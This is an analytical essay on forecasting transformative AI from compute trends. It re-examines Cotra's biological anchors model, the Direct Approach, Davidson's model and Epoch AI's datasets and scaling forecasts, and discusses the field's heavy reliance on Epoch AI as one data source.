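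In his 2023 essay *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, which Epoch AI published, Barnett gave a 47% chance of transformative AI before 2043. A reader of the essay complained that he was using an upper bound as a complete forecast. Barnett answered that his own distribution was centred on about 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms and had a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude.

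When Epoch AI released the interactive version in May 2023, its default settings gave a median of 2036 and a 70% chance by 2050. By January 2024 the defaults gave a median of 2029, with a 57% chance by 2030 and 85% by 2050. In between, Epoch AI had added the five-sevenths adjustment, changed its growth rates and fixed a bug, but had made no new measurement of the requirement. The later version's 80% interval runs from 2025 to 2084, extending much further after the median than before it, as one would expect when growth eventually slows.

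*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* takes forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress from participants in a forecasting tournament and puts them into the model. With these inputs, the probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 53% for forecasters with strong records and 65% for experts. When asked directly, the same groups had given 3.75% and 16%. The post concludes that they would very probably reject the model's assumptions. Their doubts must mostly concern the training requirement, or whether enough compute leads to transformative AI at all, rather than growth rates.

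### Criticisms of the Direct Approach

In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett wrote that the most likely outcome was that the method would be useless for forecasting, but he thought existing models were probably even worse. He also doubted that a language model's loss reveals much about its abilities.

Commenters argued that a model could learn to imitate the scientific literature without learning to extend it, because a new paper goes beyond all earlier ones. They added that research also involves experiments, which a model cannot do by reading. Barnett replied that models already wrote original poetry, so they seemed to learn skills rather than only copy examples. He accepted that good reasoning might not be enough for a large economic effect. This is a serious gap, because transformative AI is defined by its effect on society.

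Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, found the approach elegant but questioned how it models the judge. People who know they update too slowly could correct for it, and they may also misread evidence. A model might write almost perfectly but occasionally make a mistake that reveals it is a model. Sempere described the result as a forecast of an upper bound, conditional on scaling laws continuing to hold.

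That condition is demanding. By the same formula, DeepMind's Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their scaling law, has an excess loss of about 0.2. The requirement of 10³⁴ FLOP assumes that the curve holds for another ten OOM of compute, until the excess is nearly 40 times smaller. Epoch AI's researchers later found that DeepMind's published formula fit the company's results poorly. Convergence Analysis' *Now this is forecasting* put the corrected formula into a version of the model and got earlier dates, but plausible changes to k and s could delay the median by decades.

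The method also fits current training less well than it did in 2023, because pretraining loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. If those gains make transformative AI possible with less compute, the bound could still be correct but too high to be useful.

### What completed tasks rule out

Existing models have not transformed the economy, which is some evidence about the low end of the distribution. The largest known training run, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. If algorithmic efficiency had improved by a factor of 3 per year since 2020, that would equal about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods, well above the lifetime anchor's median. At a factor of 1.5 per year, closer to the rate measured at small scale, it would equal only about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, below the median. The lack of transformation counts against the lifetime anchor, but how strongly depends on the uncertain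 rate of algorithmic progress. A recent model might also need a few years of use before its economic effect became clear.

The tasks that models succeed at provide more evidence about the horizon. In 2020 Cotra guessed that short-horizon models could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of paid work, including customer service, scheduling and routine programming. GPT-3 succeeded mostly on tasks that would take a person less than a minute. Models now write substantial programs and prove new theorems, which can take people days or longer.

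Developers trained these models largely through next-token prediction, then through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Their success is evidence against the view that a model can do long tasks only if most of its training feedback takes equally long to arrive. Cotra had anticipated ways to avoid needing such slow feedback, such as combining many short steps of reasoning. These methods make the short-horizon anchor more plausible than it was in 2020.

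They don't rule out the long-horizon anchor, though. The length of a task is not the same as the horizon needed to train for it, and Cotra based her case for long horizons on the ability to learn unfamiliar skills over months as efficiently as a person. A model can solve a hard mathematical problem without having that ability. She estimated that training a model to learn new video games quickly would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Several recent runs have used more, but developers did not design them to test that estimate.

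The evolution anchor looks less likely for a similar reason. Cotra estimated that nervous systems performed about 10²⁵ FLOP every second, so Grok 4's training used less computation than a minute of evolution. Models can learn to program with so little computation, which suggests that training is far more efficient than natural selection for at least some abilities, though the most difficult remaining ability may not be one of them.

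Even removing both the lifetime and evolution anchors would take away only 15% of the weight. The medians of the other four anchors span seven orders of magnitude, from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP. If growth continued at the measured rate, developers would cross that range in six years, compared with about 19 years at Cotra's rate.

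## Running the forecast again with measured inputs

Cotra released her spreadsheet along with the report, so anyone could replace her inputs and get a new date. The results have ranged from about 2030 to about 2090.

### Forecasters' inputs in 2022

The latest date comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. About 30 of them answered questions close to Cotra's inputs for prices, spending and efficiency. Hadshar put their median answers into Cotra's spreadsheet but kept its training-requirements distribution, because the tournament had no questions about it.

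The table compares both forecasts with the later estimates by Epoch AI, Cottier and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu, and Ho and colleagues. Growth rates are per year, and the forecasts' rates are converted from doubling times.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | $40 million in 2023, about $400 million by mid-2026 |
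| Growth in spending | 1.32 times | 1.09 times | 2.4 times |
| Growth in FLOP per dollar | 1.32 times | 1.18 times | 1.3 to 1.5 times |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 1.22 to 1.41 times | 1.54 times (ImageNet only) | 2.5 times for images, about 3 for language |

With these inputs, the spreadsheet gives much later dates than Cotra's. The aggressive and conservative rows use the ends of a 90% interval around the superforecasters' median answers.

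| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2070 | By 2100 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 8% | 46% | – | 78% | about 2050 |
| Superforecasters, aggressive | 6% | 32% | – | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 35% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, conservative | 1% | 7% | – | 31% | after 2100 |

Spending growth caused more of the difference than any other input, and it was also the superforecasters' worst forecast. GPT-4's cost passed their forecast for the end of 2024 less than five months after the tournament closed. At the growth rate their forecasts implied, the largest run would cost about $300 million in 2050, less than the record in Poleg's chart for July 2026. Many of them had estimated the current cost and applied a modest multiplier. Cotra instead estimated what a company would pay for a transformative system, and her estimate was much closer.

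The superforecasters did not believe the spreadsheet's output either. Asked directly, they gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as world output growing more than 15% in a year. They gave a 13% chance of AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or have a comparable effect, by the same date, so part of their doubt was about whether such AI would speed up growth that much.

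### Cotra's own revision

In August 2022, Cotra moved her personal median from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She gave several reasons:

- She lowered the bar for transformative AI. Automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate other sciences.
- A system that automates AI research might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, which made short training horizons more plausible.
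- She gave explicit weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain would be enough.
- She expected AI to attract more research funding and to take over some of the research, so hardware and algorithms could improve faster than past trends implied.
- Deep learning had continued to improve with scale, and progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters predicted.
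- She raised her estimate of FLOP per dollar in 2020 nearly tenfold.

Measured trends had little to do with this. The first three changes concern the training requirement, and the last corrects a level rather than a growth rate. She still assumed that hardware prices halve every 2.5 years, and she did not list a faster measured rate of algorithmic progress among her reasons. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate came out four months later.

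Nvidia's A100 was two to three times as powerful as the V100 she had used, large companies paid a third to a half of her rental price, and utilisation had risen from a third to about half. Together, these hardware corrections raise computation per dollar by a factor of about 9.4 (2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5). At her growth rate of 0.39 orders of magnitude (OOM) per year, this brings the date forward by only two and a half years.

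It is unclear whether the correction improved Cotra's estimate. Hadshar judged in 2023 that Cotra's new value for 2025, 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, would be more accurate than the superforecasters' 7 × 10¹⁷ for 2024. But Cotra's original value of 4 × 10¹⁷ is closer to what an H100 bought in 2025 delivers per dollar over two years, so it seems more accurate unless chips stay in use much longer.

Some of her changes pushed the date later. She thought a $1 billion run by 2025 had become less likely, and she was surprised that companies had not found more commercial uses for language models. She also accounted for Hoffmann and colleagues' rule for how much training data a model needs. At 20 examples per parameter, her central model needs 6 × 10¹⁵ examples instead of 6.5 × 10¹⁴. That raises the training requirement about ninefold and almost exactly cancels the hardware correction.

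### Fixed values and fixed ceilings

Marius Hobbhahn, formerly of Epoch AI, shared Barnett's objection to single values for the core inputs. Astral Codex Ten quotes him as saying the inputs should be distributions that change over time. Scott Alexander, the blog's author, adds that distributions would have let Cotra run a formal sensitivity analysis, which might have identified algorithmic efficiency as a crucial input.

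Whether it would have done so depends on the range she chose. In 2025, the gap between the largest affordable run and the median of the medium-horizon anchor was 7.9 OOM, before counting efficiency gains since 2020. If efficiency grows by a OOM per year and training compute by c,

crossing year = 2025 + (7.9 − 5 × a) / (a + c)

Cotra's values, a = 0.15 and c = 0.24, give 2043. Varying the halving time for the requirement from 16 months, the published figure for images, to three and a half years, her slowest value, moves the date from about 2040 to 2048. Given that range, an analyst would probably not have called the halving time a crucial input. But Hernandez and Brown, in the paper Cotra relied on most, had also found a halving time of six months for translation, which gives 2031.

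The formula also ignores Cotra's fixed ceilings on efficiency gains. She capped gains for the medium-horizon anchor at about 3 OOM, so growth in compute has to cover the other 4.9 OOM, which takes 20 years at 0.24 OOM per year. Faster algorithmic progress therefore cannot bring the date forward from about 2045. This may be why Hadshar found that slowing the superforecasters' efficiency rate, as Cotra had slowed hers, barely changed the output.

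### Davidson's model and the 2025 recalculation

Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy published a successor to Cotra's model in 2023. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson used Cotra's method to set the training requirement, and Epoch AI later did the same in GATE, its model of AI and the economy. Davidson added a feedback loop in which AI does a growing share of the research on chips and algorithms, which speeds up its own improvement.

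In Davidson's model, the share of tasks that AI can do rises with effective compute, rather than AI becoming transformative at a single threshold. In the central case, going from 1% to 20% of tasks takes two orders of magnitude more effective compute, and going from 20% to all of them takes another four. Full automation requires 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Accounts of the model give 2040 or 2043 as the date for full automation, about a decade before Cotra's date.

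In 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten, John Crox published a report card on Davidson's model using Epoch AI's data. Alexander summarises the result as effective compute growing 10.7 times per year where Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6:

measured: 3.6 (training compute) × 3.0 (efficiency) ≈ 10.7

expected: 2.8 (training compute) × 1.3 (efficiency) ≈ 3.6

The figure of 2.8 is 3.6 divided by 1.3. Growth was therefore about 1.03 OOM per year instead of 0.56. Efficiency accounts for 0.36 of the 0.47 OOM difference, or 77%. Alexander concludes that "mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project", and reports that the model gives 2030 when Crox puts in the measured values.

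Crox's own calculation gives less support for this conclusion because it changed both the growth rates and the training requirement, which Crox lowered from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. To get this figure, Crox guessed that the best models of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, estimated their effective compute at about 10²⁷ FLOP, and used Davidson's curve to find how much more compute full automation would take.

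| Settings | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original | 2040 |
| Measured growth rates | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |
| Average of three scenarios with both changes | 2030 |

Measured growth alone brings the date forward by about five years, and the guess about research tasks brings it forward by eight. The guess has some support from tests in which models matched researchers who had a few hours for a task, but nobody had measured the 2.5% share, and Crox considered anything from 1 to 10% reasonable. The three scenarios use different values for this share, the remaining gap and the slowdown in growth, and they give dates of 2026, 2027 to 2028, and 2035.

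### Whether one parameter spoiled the forecast

How much of the error comes from algorithmic efficiency depends on which growth rates one compares. Crox estimated that effective compute in Davidson's original model grows by a factor of 2.5 per year, not 3.6. The settings imply that the compute used in the largest run grows by a factor of about 1.9 per year (the product of 1.19 for the share of world output spent on chips, 1.55 for the share of chips used in training, and 1.03 for economic growth). Cotra's values from 2025 give a similar total.

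| Comparison | Expected growth per year | Measured growth per year | Share of the error from efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's figures | 2.8 × 1.3 ≈ 3.6 | 3.6 × 3.0 ≈ 10.7 | 77% |
| Davidson's original settings, Crox's measurements | 1.9 × 1.3 ≈ 2.5 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 53% |
| Cotra's values from 2025, latest estimates | 1.7 × 1.4 ≈ 2.5 | 5 × 3 = 15 | 42% |

Alexander's conclusion is right about the years up to 2025, because training compute grew about as fast as Cotra expected and nearly all of her error was in efficiency. But most of the wait she predicted came after 2025, when she expected compute growth to slow sharply. If compute keeps growing 5 times per year, her spending forecast will have been as serious a mistake as her efficiency forecast.

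The next table shows how the two inputs combine under the same formula, without Cotra's ceiling on efficiency. In the last column, spending grows by a factor of 3.5 per year from $1 billion in 2025 until it reaches 1% of American GDP. After that, compute grows only as hardware gets cheaper and the economy grows.

| Growth in efficiency per year | Compute grows 1.7 times per year | Compute grows 5 times per year | 5 times per year until the spending ceiling |
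|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41 times (Cotra) | 2043 | 2033 | 2039 |
| 1.5 times | 2042 | 2033 | 2038 |
| 3 times | 2033 | 2030 | 2030 |
| 10 times | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

Correcting efficiency alone moves the date from 2043 to 2033. Correcting compute alone also gives 2033 if developers can keep raising their spending without limit, but 2039 if they can't. Efficiency is therefore the more important correction, as Alexander says, though it requires changing both the growth rate and the ceiling.

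The size of that correction is much less certain than a measured value of 3.0 suggests, because Ho's updated interval for efficiency growth in language models runs from 1.5 to 64 times per year. If the true rate is 1.5, Cotra's rate was nearly right, and replacing it moves her date by only a year. If it is 64, developers would have crossed the medium-horizon requirement before 2025. No transformative model appeared, so either efficiency grew more slowly than that or the requirement is higher.

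The 2033 date in the first column also assumes that slower growth in compute would not slow efficiency gains. The date becomes 2035 if half of the efficiency gains depend on larger training runs, and 2037 if 88% do.

### Keeping the requirement from 2020

A forecaster who updates only the growth rates still relies on the compute requirement that Cotra chose in 2020. One can object that this corrects only the measurable inputs and then treats the resulting date as the model's forecast. This is a reasonable objection because changing the requirement instead could have produced a similar date. For example, keeping all of Cotra's growth rates but setting the requirement to the median of her short-horizon anchor, 10³¹ FLOP, gives about 2036.

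Alexander argues that the choice of anchor matters little. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so using only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the result. He adds that the differences between horizons are small next to the 12 OOM that developers had to cross from 2020. But the cancelling shows only that the extreme anchors do not move the median, not that the middle one is correct. And the medians for the short and long horizons are 7 OOM apart, more than half of the 12 OOM.

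A reader of the retrospective suspected that if Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress in 2020, she might have unintentionally adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable again. Alexander replied that she had little freedom because she had only one study to work from. The reader pointed out that her 2022 revision had shortened the forecast through several other changes. The revision shows that the model had enough adjustable parts to produce quite different dates, though it doesn't show that social pressure influenced her.

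Cotra's lower bar and Crox's estimate of automated research later reduced the requirement, which brings the date forward, while Hoffmann and colleagues' result raised it. A ninefold increase in the requirement delays the date by less than a year at the measured growth rates, compared with two and a half years at Cotra's rates.

Alexander also notes that 2030 matches current opinion about when such AI will arrive. The match is weak confirmation, because some of the people who hold that opinion use Epoch AI's data or models derived from Cotra's.

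## How the datasets are used without the anchors

Many people who use Epoch AI's measurements never put them into Cotra's model or any other forecast of transformative AI. They want to know how fast computing power is growing, who owns it or how much electricity it will need, and they can answer these questions without knowing what it would take to train a transformative model.

### Who uses the measurements

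The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on general-purpose AI, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It estimates that the training compute of the largest models grows about fivefold each year. If this continues for five years, developers could use roughly 3,000 times more compute by 2030 (5⁵ = 3,125).

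Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for 2030 rather than turning this figure into a date for any particular ability. The scenarios come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and have AI progress stalling, slowing, continuing or accelerating. If progress stalls, AI systems still need detailed prompts and human review. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people at cognitive work. Bengio and colleagues consider all four scenarios plausible.

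Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey, takes its charts of model size, training compute, dataset size and training time from Epoch AI's list of notable models. It also uses the list to compare countries and sectors. By this count, the United States produced 50 notable models in 2025 and China 30, and companies alone produced 87 of the 95 worldwide. Stanford HAI warns that the list is a selection, not a census. The website Our World in Data republishes Epoch AI's database for general readers.

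The use closest to Cotra's comes from Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper on how AI might develop after it reaches human level. They multiply three yearly growth rates, taken largely from Epoch AI's work:

1.5 (compute per dollar) × 2.5 (investment) × 3 (algorithmic efficiency) ≈ 11

They round this down to 10 times per year. The product is the left-hand side of the crossing rule, but there is no training requirement on the right-hand side.

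Over a decade, growth at that rate multiplies effective compute by 10 billion. Investment would have to rise about 9,500-fold, which is impossible because it starts at nearly $1 trillion per year and would end far above the world's output. To allow for doubts about investment, Genewein and colleagues make a second calculation that counts only cheaper hardware and better algorithms. The cost of a fixed task then falls by at least a factor of 4 per year, so work that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. They consider compute growth fairly easy to forecast but the resulting abilities much harder to forecast.

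Other users need only one part of the data. In its 2025 impact report, Epoch AI (2026) lists citations by the US Federal Reserve and the International Energy Agency. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, a German think tank, used the database of computing clusters to compare Germany's capacity with other countries', and the results informed talks with senior policymakers. Epoch AI chose which users to quote, so these examples show the range of uses but not how common each is.

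### A forecast with no anchor

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (Epoch AI, 2024) is the clearest forecast built from these data without any anchor. Training compute was then growing about fourfold per year, and Epoch AI asked whether a physical limit would stop this growth before 2030. For each of four constraints, it estimated the supply in 2030, the share that one developer could get, and the largest training run that share would allow. It assumed that a run lasts two to nine months.

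| Constraint | Supply for one run by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several American sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

**Power.** American data centres had a capacity of about 40 GW, which would reach 90 GW by 2030 if it grew 15% per year. Uses other than AI would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run, the run would have about 8 GW.

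To estimate how much a run needs, Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1-405B, whose 16,000 chips required 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. But chips would become about 4 times as energy-efficient, 8-bit numbers would double the efficiency again, and runs would last 3 times as long:

27 megawatts × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 GW

**Chips.** The run would take almost 20 million H100 equivalents. Factories could produce enough silicon, but two later steps were holding up production: packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, and making the fast memory itself. Epoch AI expected AI chip production to grow 30 to 100% per year. In its median projection, 100 million H100 equivalents would be available for a single run.

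Epoch AI's data estimate adds images and video to the stock of text. The internet holds perhaps 10 trillion images and as many seconds of video. At 22 tokens for each image or second, these add about 400 trillion tokens, nearly doubling the stock. The 22 is a guess within a range of 2 to 290, and nobody knows how much a language model would learn from so much video. The estimate leaves out synthetic data.

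**Latency.** Developers train a model on batches of text. Each batch has to pass through the model's layers in order, and the model needs the result before it starts on the next batch, so

shortest training time = number of batches × number of layers × shortest time per layer

Larger models have more layers and train on more text, so their minimum training time grows no matter how many chips a developer owns. Larger batches shorten training, but beyond a certain size they add little to what the model learns. With batches of 60 million tokens, the largest model a developer could train in nine months would have about 700 trillion parameters and take 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Delays between servers lower this limit.

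Epoch AI gave most inputs a range, simulated many combinations and concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Power was the constraint most likely to limit the size of a run first, followed by chips. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4. The largest runs of 2024 used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and six more years of growth at 4 times per year would bring that to almost exactly 2 × 10²⁹, so Epoch AI concluded that the trend could continue.

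The forecast does not predict what a model from such a run could do, beyond suggesting an advance as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It also does not cover whether anyone would pay for the run, which Epoch AI expected to need a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Cotra had tried to answer that question with her spending forecast.

### How the forecast looks in late 2026

Chip production has grown about as expected. Epoch AI assumed that chips would get 44% faster each year. Together with its range for the number of chips, this implies that new computing capacity grows by a factor of 1.9 to 2.9 per year. The measured factor since 2024 is about 2.5. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

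The world's stock of AI chips had reached 17.1 million H100 equivalents, according to Stanford HAI. If it grew 2.5 times per year for four more years, it would reach about 670 million. Epoch AI had assumed that one training run could use 26% of the stock. That share would be about 170 million, well above the median of 100 million in Epoch AI's forecast.

The power estimate looks too cautious. In 2024, Epoch AI expected American AI data centres to have 30 GW by 2030. Stanford HAI already puts the worldwide figure at 29.6 GW. Although the first figure covers only the United States, such a large worldwide total this early suggests that electricity has limited construction less than Epoch AI expected.

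The assumption that the largest training runs would get steadily longer has held up less well. They have stayed near three months since GPT-4. If that continues, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need roughly 15 GW rather than 6 GW. This is still within the range for several sites, but it is three times the most that Epoch AI expected at one campus. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the data centres would cost about $570 billion instead of $230 billion.

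Individual sites are growing fast enough so far. The largest, Colossus 2, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If the capacity of the largest site keeps growing 3.3 times per year, it will reach the necessary 20 million around the start of 2029. Known plans imply slower growth. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. At that pace, 2.2 times per year, the largest site would reach 20 million in early 2030. But companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, so they may not yet have announced the sites that will be largest in 2030.

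Grok 4 is still the largest known training run. It used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, which was ahead of the 2024 trend. To reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the middle of 2030, the record would have to grow by a factor of 3.3 per year from then on.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, again found that compute, data, power and investment could all keep growing until 2030. According to the report, the most credible reasons for a break in the trend are changes in investors' mood, strict regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research.

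Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* is less optimistic about the companies' total compute. It guesses that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time needed to plan and build. OpenAI's stock of compute is worth over $15 billion and is growing by a factor of 2.2 per year. At that pace it would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. Training runs could still grow faster than the stock for a while if developers used a bigger share of it for their largest run.

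On the forum LessWrong, *Slowdown After 2028* argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. Scaling that took about six years after ChatGPT appeared would then take 20 to 25 years. If so, a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP could still be feasible in 2030, but the trend would not continue at the same rate beyond that. So the 2024 forecast still seems right about what is physically possible, but the main uncertainty is money, which the forecast left out.

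### What Epoch AI measures now

In June 2024, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* page had five headings: training compute, training data, computational performance, algorithmic improvements and training costs. These nearly matched the inputs to Cotra's model. By November 2026, the successor page had headline figures for training compute, chip performance per dollar, newly installed computing capacity, the largest data centre, the time it takes to build one, and a capability score. Training costs appeared only in the accompanying text, and algorithmic efficiency and the data stock no longer had headline figures.

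Companies' secrecy probably explains much of this change, since outsiders can track data centres and chip sales but can't see how much text a company trained its models on. The interval for algorithmic efficiency, 1.5 to 64 times per year, would also be too wide to make a good headline figure.

The capability score is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a benchmark scale that grew out of the Rosetta Stone study. Epoch AI introduced it in October 2025. A model needs at least four benchmark scores to be included. By definition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. To help readers interpret other values, Epoch AI publishes curves that convert them into expected scores on each benchmark.

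Ho and colleagues designed the underlying method to use no information about release dates or compute. This is useful for closed models because much less is known about the compute behind them, as an Epoch AI researcher notes in the comments on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind told Epoch AI that the method helps the company understand its internal models and make decisions about them. Anthropic used a version in its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, according to the web page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

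Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on the index has risen 14 points per year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason at length. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* (2026) tested whether the speed-up was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted the following six months. On three of four measures, including the index, separate straight lines for reasoning and other models predicted best, and the reasoning line rose two to three times as fast.

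The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It is a set of coding problems on which models get five attempts and no outside tools, and it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models intensively. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other fields.

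Most of the other new datasets cover AI chips (their sales, owners, users and components), data centres, and the revenue, funding and staff of AI companies. At the end of 2025, for example, five large cloud companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. In November 2026, Epoch AI added a measure of how much work chips can do when they run AI agents, which depends on memory and communication between chips as well as on operations per second. By this measure, capacity grew 4.6 times in a year, while operations per second grew 2.6 times.

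Most of these quantities are not inputs to Cotra's model. They are useful for studying energy demand, competition between companies or export controls, and several help researchers estimate the largest training run developers can afford when the developers disclose nothing about it.

### Why the data outlasted the model

People may use the datasets without the anchors because outsiders can check the data, whereas nobody can check in the same way whether the long-horizon anchor deserves a weight of 15%. Epoch AI publishes its files, with notes on many entries, under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit. Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* quotes Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, who several times suspected an error and then found from its working that Epoch AI was right.

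Data on new models also keep improving the estimates of growth rates, but add little to what is known about the training requirement. Growth rates are also useful to people who disagree on other questions about AI. The OECD's scenarios include one in which larger training runs stop producing worthwhile gains and one in which AI reaches human level by 2030, and both start from the same measured trends. Someone who thinks the brain is irrelevant to machine learning can use Epoch AI's figures without accepting any of Cotra's argument about the brain.

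A compute trend alone doesn't give a date for transformative AI. If efficiency has grown by a factor of 3 per year since 2020, the 2030 training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP equals about 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 methods, just short of the median for Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. If efficiency has grown by a factor of 1.5 per year, the run equals about 10³¹ FLOP, the median for the short-horizon anchor. Whether either amount is enough for a transformative model depends on which anchor is right, if any is, and Epoch AI's forecast doesn't address that question.

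People who need a date therefore still have to supply a threshold. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, told Epoch AI that its reports often supplied input values for an updated analysis of AI timelines, which matters to the funder's grantmaking. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the Capabilities Index to estimate recent software progress for a new timelines model.

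Others have replaced a threshold in FLOP with one based on human performance. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the index into four kinds of ability and includes scores for people at several skill levels. It finds that the best models reached the level of a skilled generalist at agentic tasks around the summer of 2026, and would pass the top human levels in "fluid intelligence" in 2027 and 2028 if the trend stays linear. But four of its ten runs converged on a different solution that moves these dates by months to years. It also cautions that passing every human level in scientific knowledge may reflect breadth of recall more than the ability to do science. This threshold is easier to measure than Cotra's, but it still takes a separate argument to show that a model that passes it would transform the economy.

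A second argument for the model is that it showed people what to measure. The volunteers began their spreadsheet without it, but multiplying spending, prices and efficiency into a single quantity owes a good deal to Cotra. Astral Codex Ten credits her with the bet that progress would be smooth and measurable in effective compute, and describes that bet as mostly right. The link is also personal, since Cotra and Tom Davidson were both on Epoch AI's board in January 2026.

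The datasets are widely read more because they are easy to check and reuse than because the model was influential, since most of their readers never wanted a date for transformative AI. Readers who do want one still need something to replace the anchors.

### Many reports, one source

A drawback of the data's wide use is that much of what governments, researchers and journalists know about AI's growth now comes from one organisation, which had 21 full-time staff in 2025.

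The first worry is that companies disclose so little about their largest models. Stanford HAI accepts that nobody can fully substantiate its comparison of American and Chinese training compute for recent years. The problem is getting worse as Epoch AI's database grows. In 2024, Epoch AI added more than 1,200 models but only about 170 estimates of training compute. A chart with thousands of models can therefore seem to contain much more information about the frontier than it does.

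Funding is another concern. Epoch AI raised $10.3 million from donors and clients in 2025, 83% of it from the grants it lists from Coefficient Giving. Google DeepMind paid for *AI in 2030* and for the research behind the Capabilities Index, and its researchers then cited Epoch AI's work in *From AGI to ASI*. The AI Index has also commissioned research from Epoch AI.

None of this shows that anyone has influenced a number. The greater risk may be that funders influence what gets measured. A funder interested in AI timelines and companies interested in scaling will tend to pay for data on compute and benchmarks. Epoch AI would also find it hard to continue at its present size if its main donor lost interest.

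The *International AI Safety Report*, the AI Index, Our World in Data and a Google DeepMind paper all rely on Epoch AI's database, so similar growth rates in the four are not independent evidence. If Epoch AI's estimates for recent models were too high, all four would overstate growth. Anson Ho and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI also worked on the *International AI Safety Report*, Ho in the writing group and Sevilla as a reviewer.

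Reports that copy figures also miss later corrections. In their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues write that algorithmic efficiency has improved by a factor of 2 to 6 per year, citing a 2024 study. That range matches the interval in the preprint of *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, but the final version gives a considerably wider one. A policymaker who reads the report would think the rate is far more certain than the researchers who measured it think it is.

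Figures can also change meaning in a summary. The overview of the Stanford HAI chapter describes the computing power "behind these models" as growing 3.3 times per year. The chapter later shows that this is the growth rate of the world's total AI computing capacity. The compute used to train frontier models has grown faster, at 5 times per year.

Some independent checks exist. Analysts such as SemiAnalysis track data centres separately, and outsiders have rebuilt the Capabilities Index from its published data. But a second team estimating training compute would have to work from the same few disclosures. It could catch mistakes in Epoch AI's arithmetic, but only the developers could fill the gaps in what has been disclosed.
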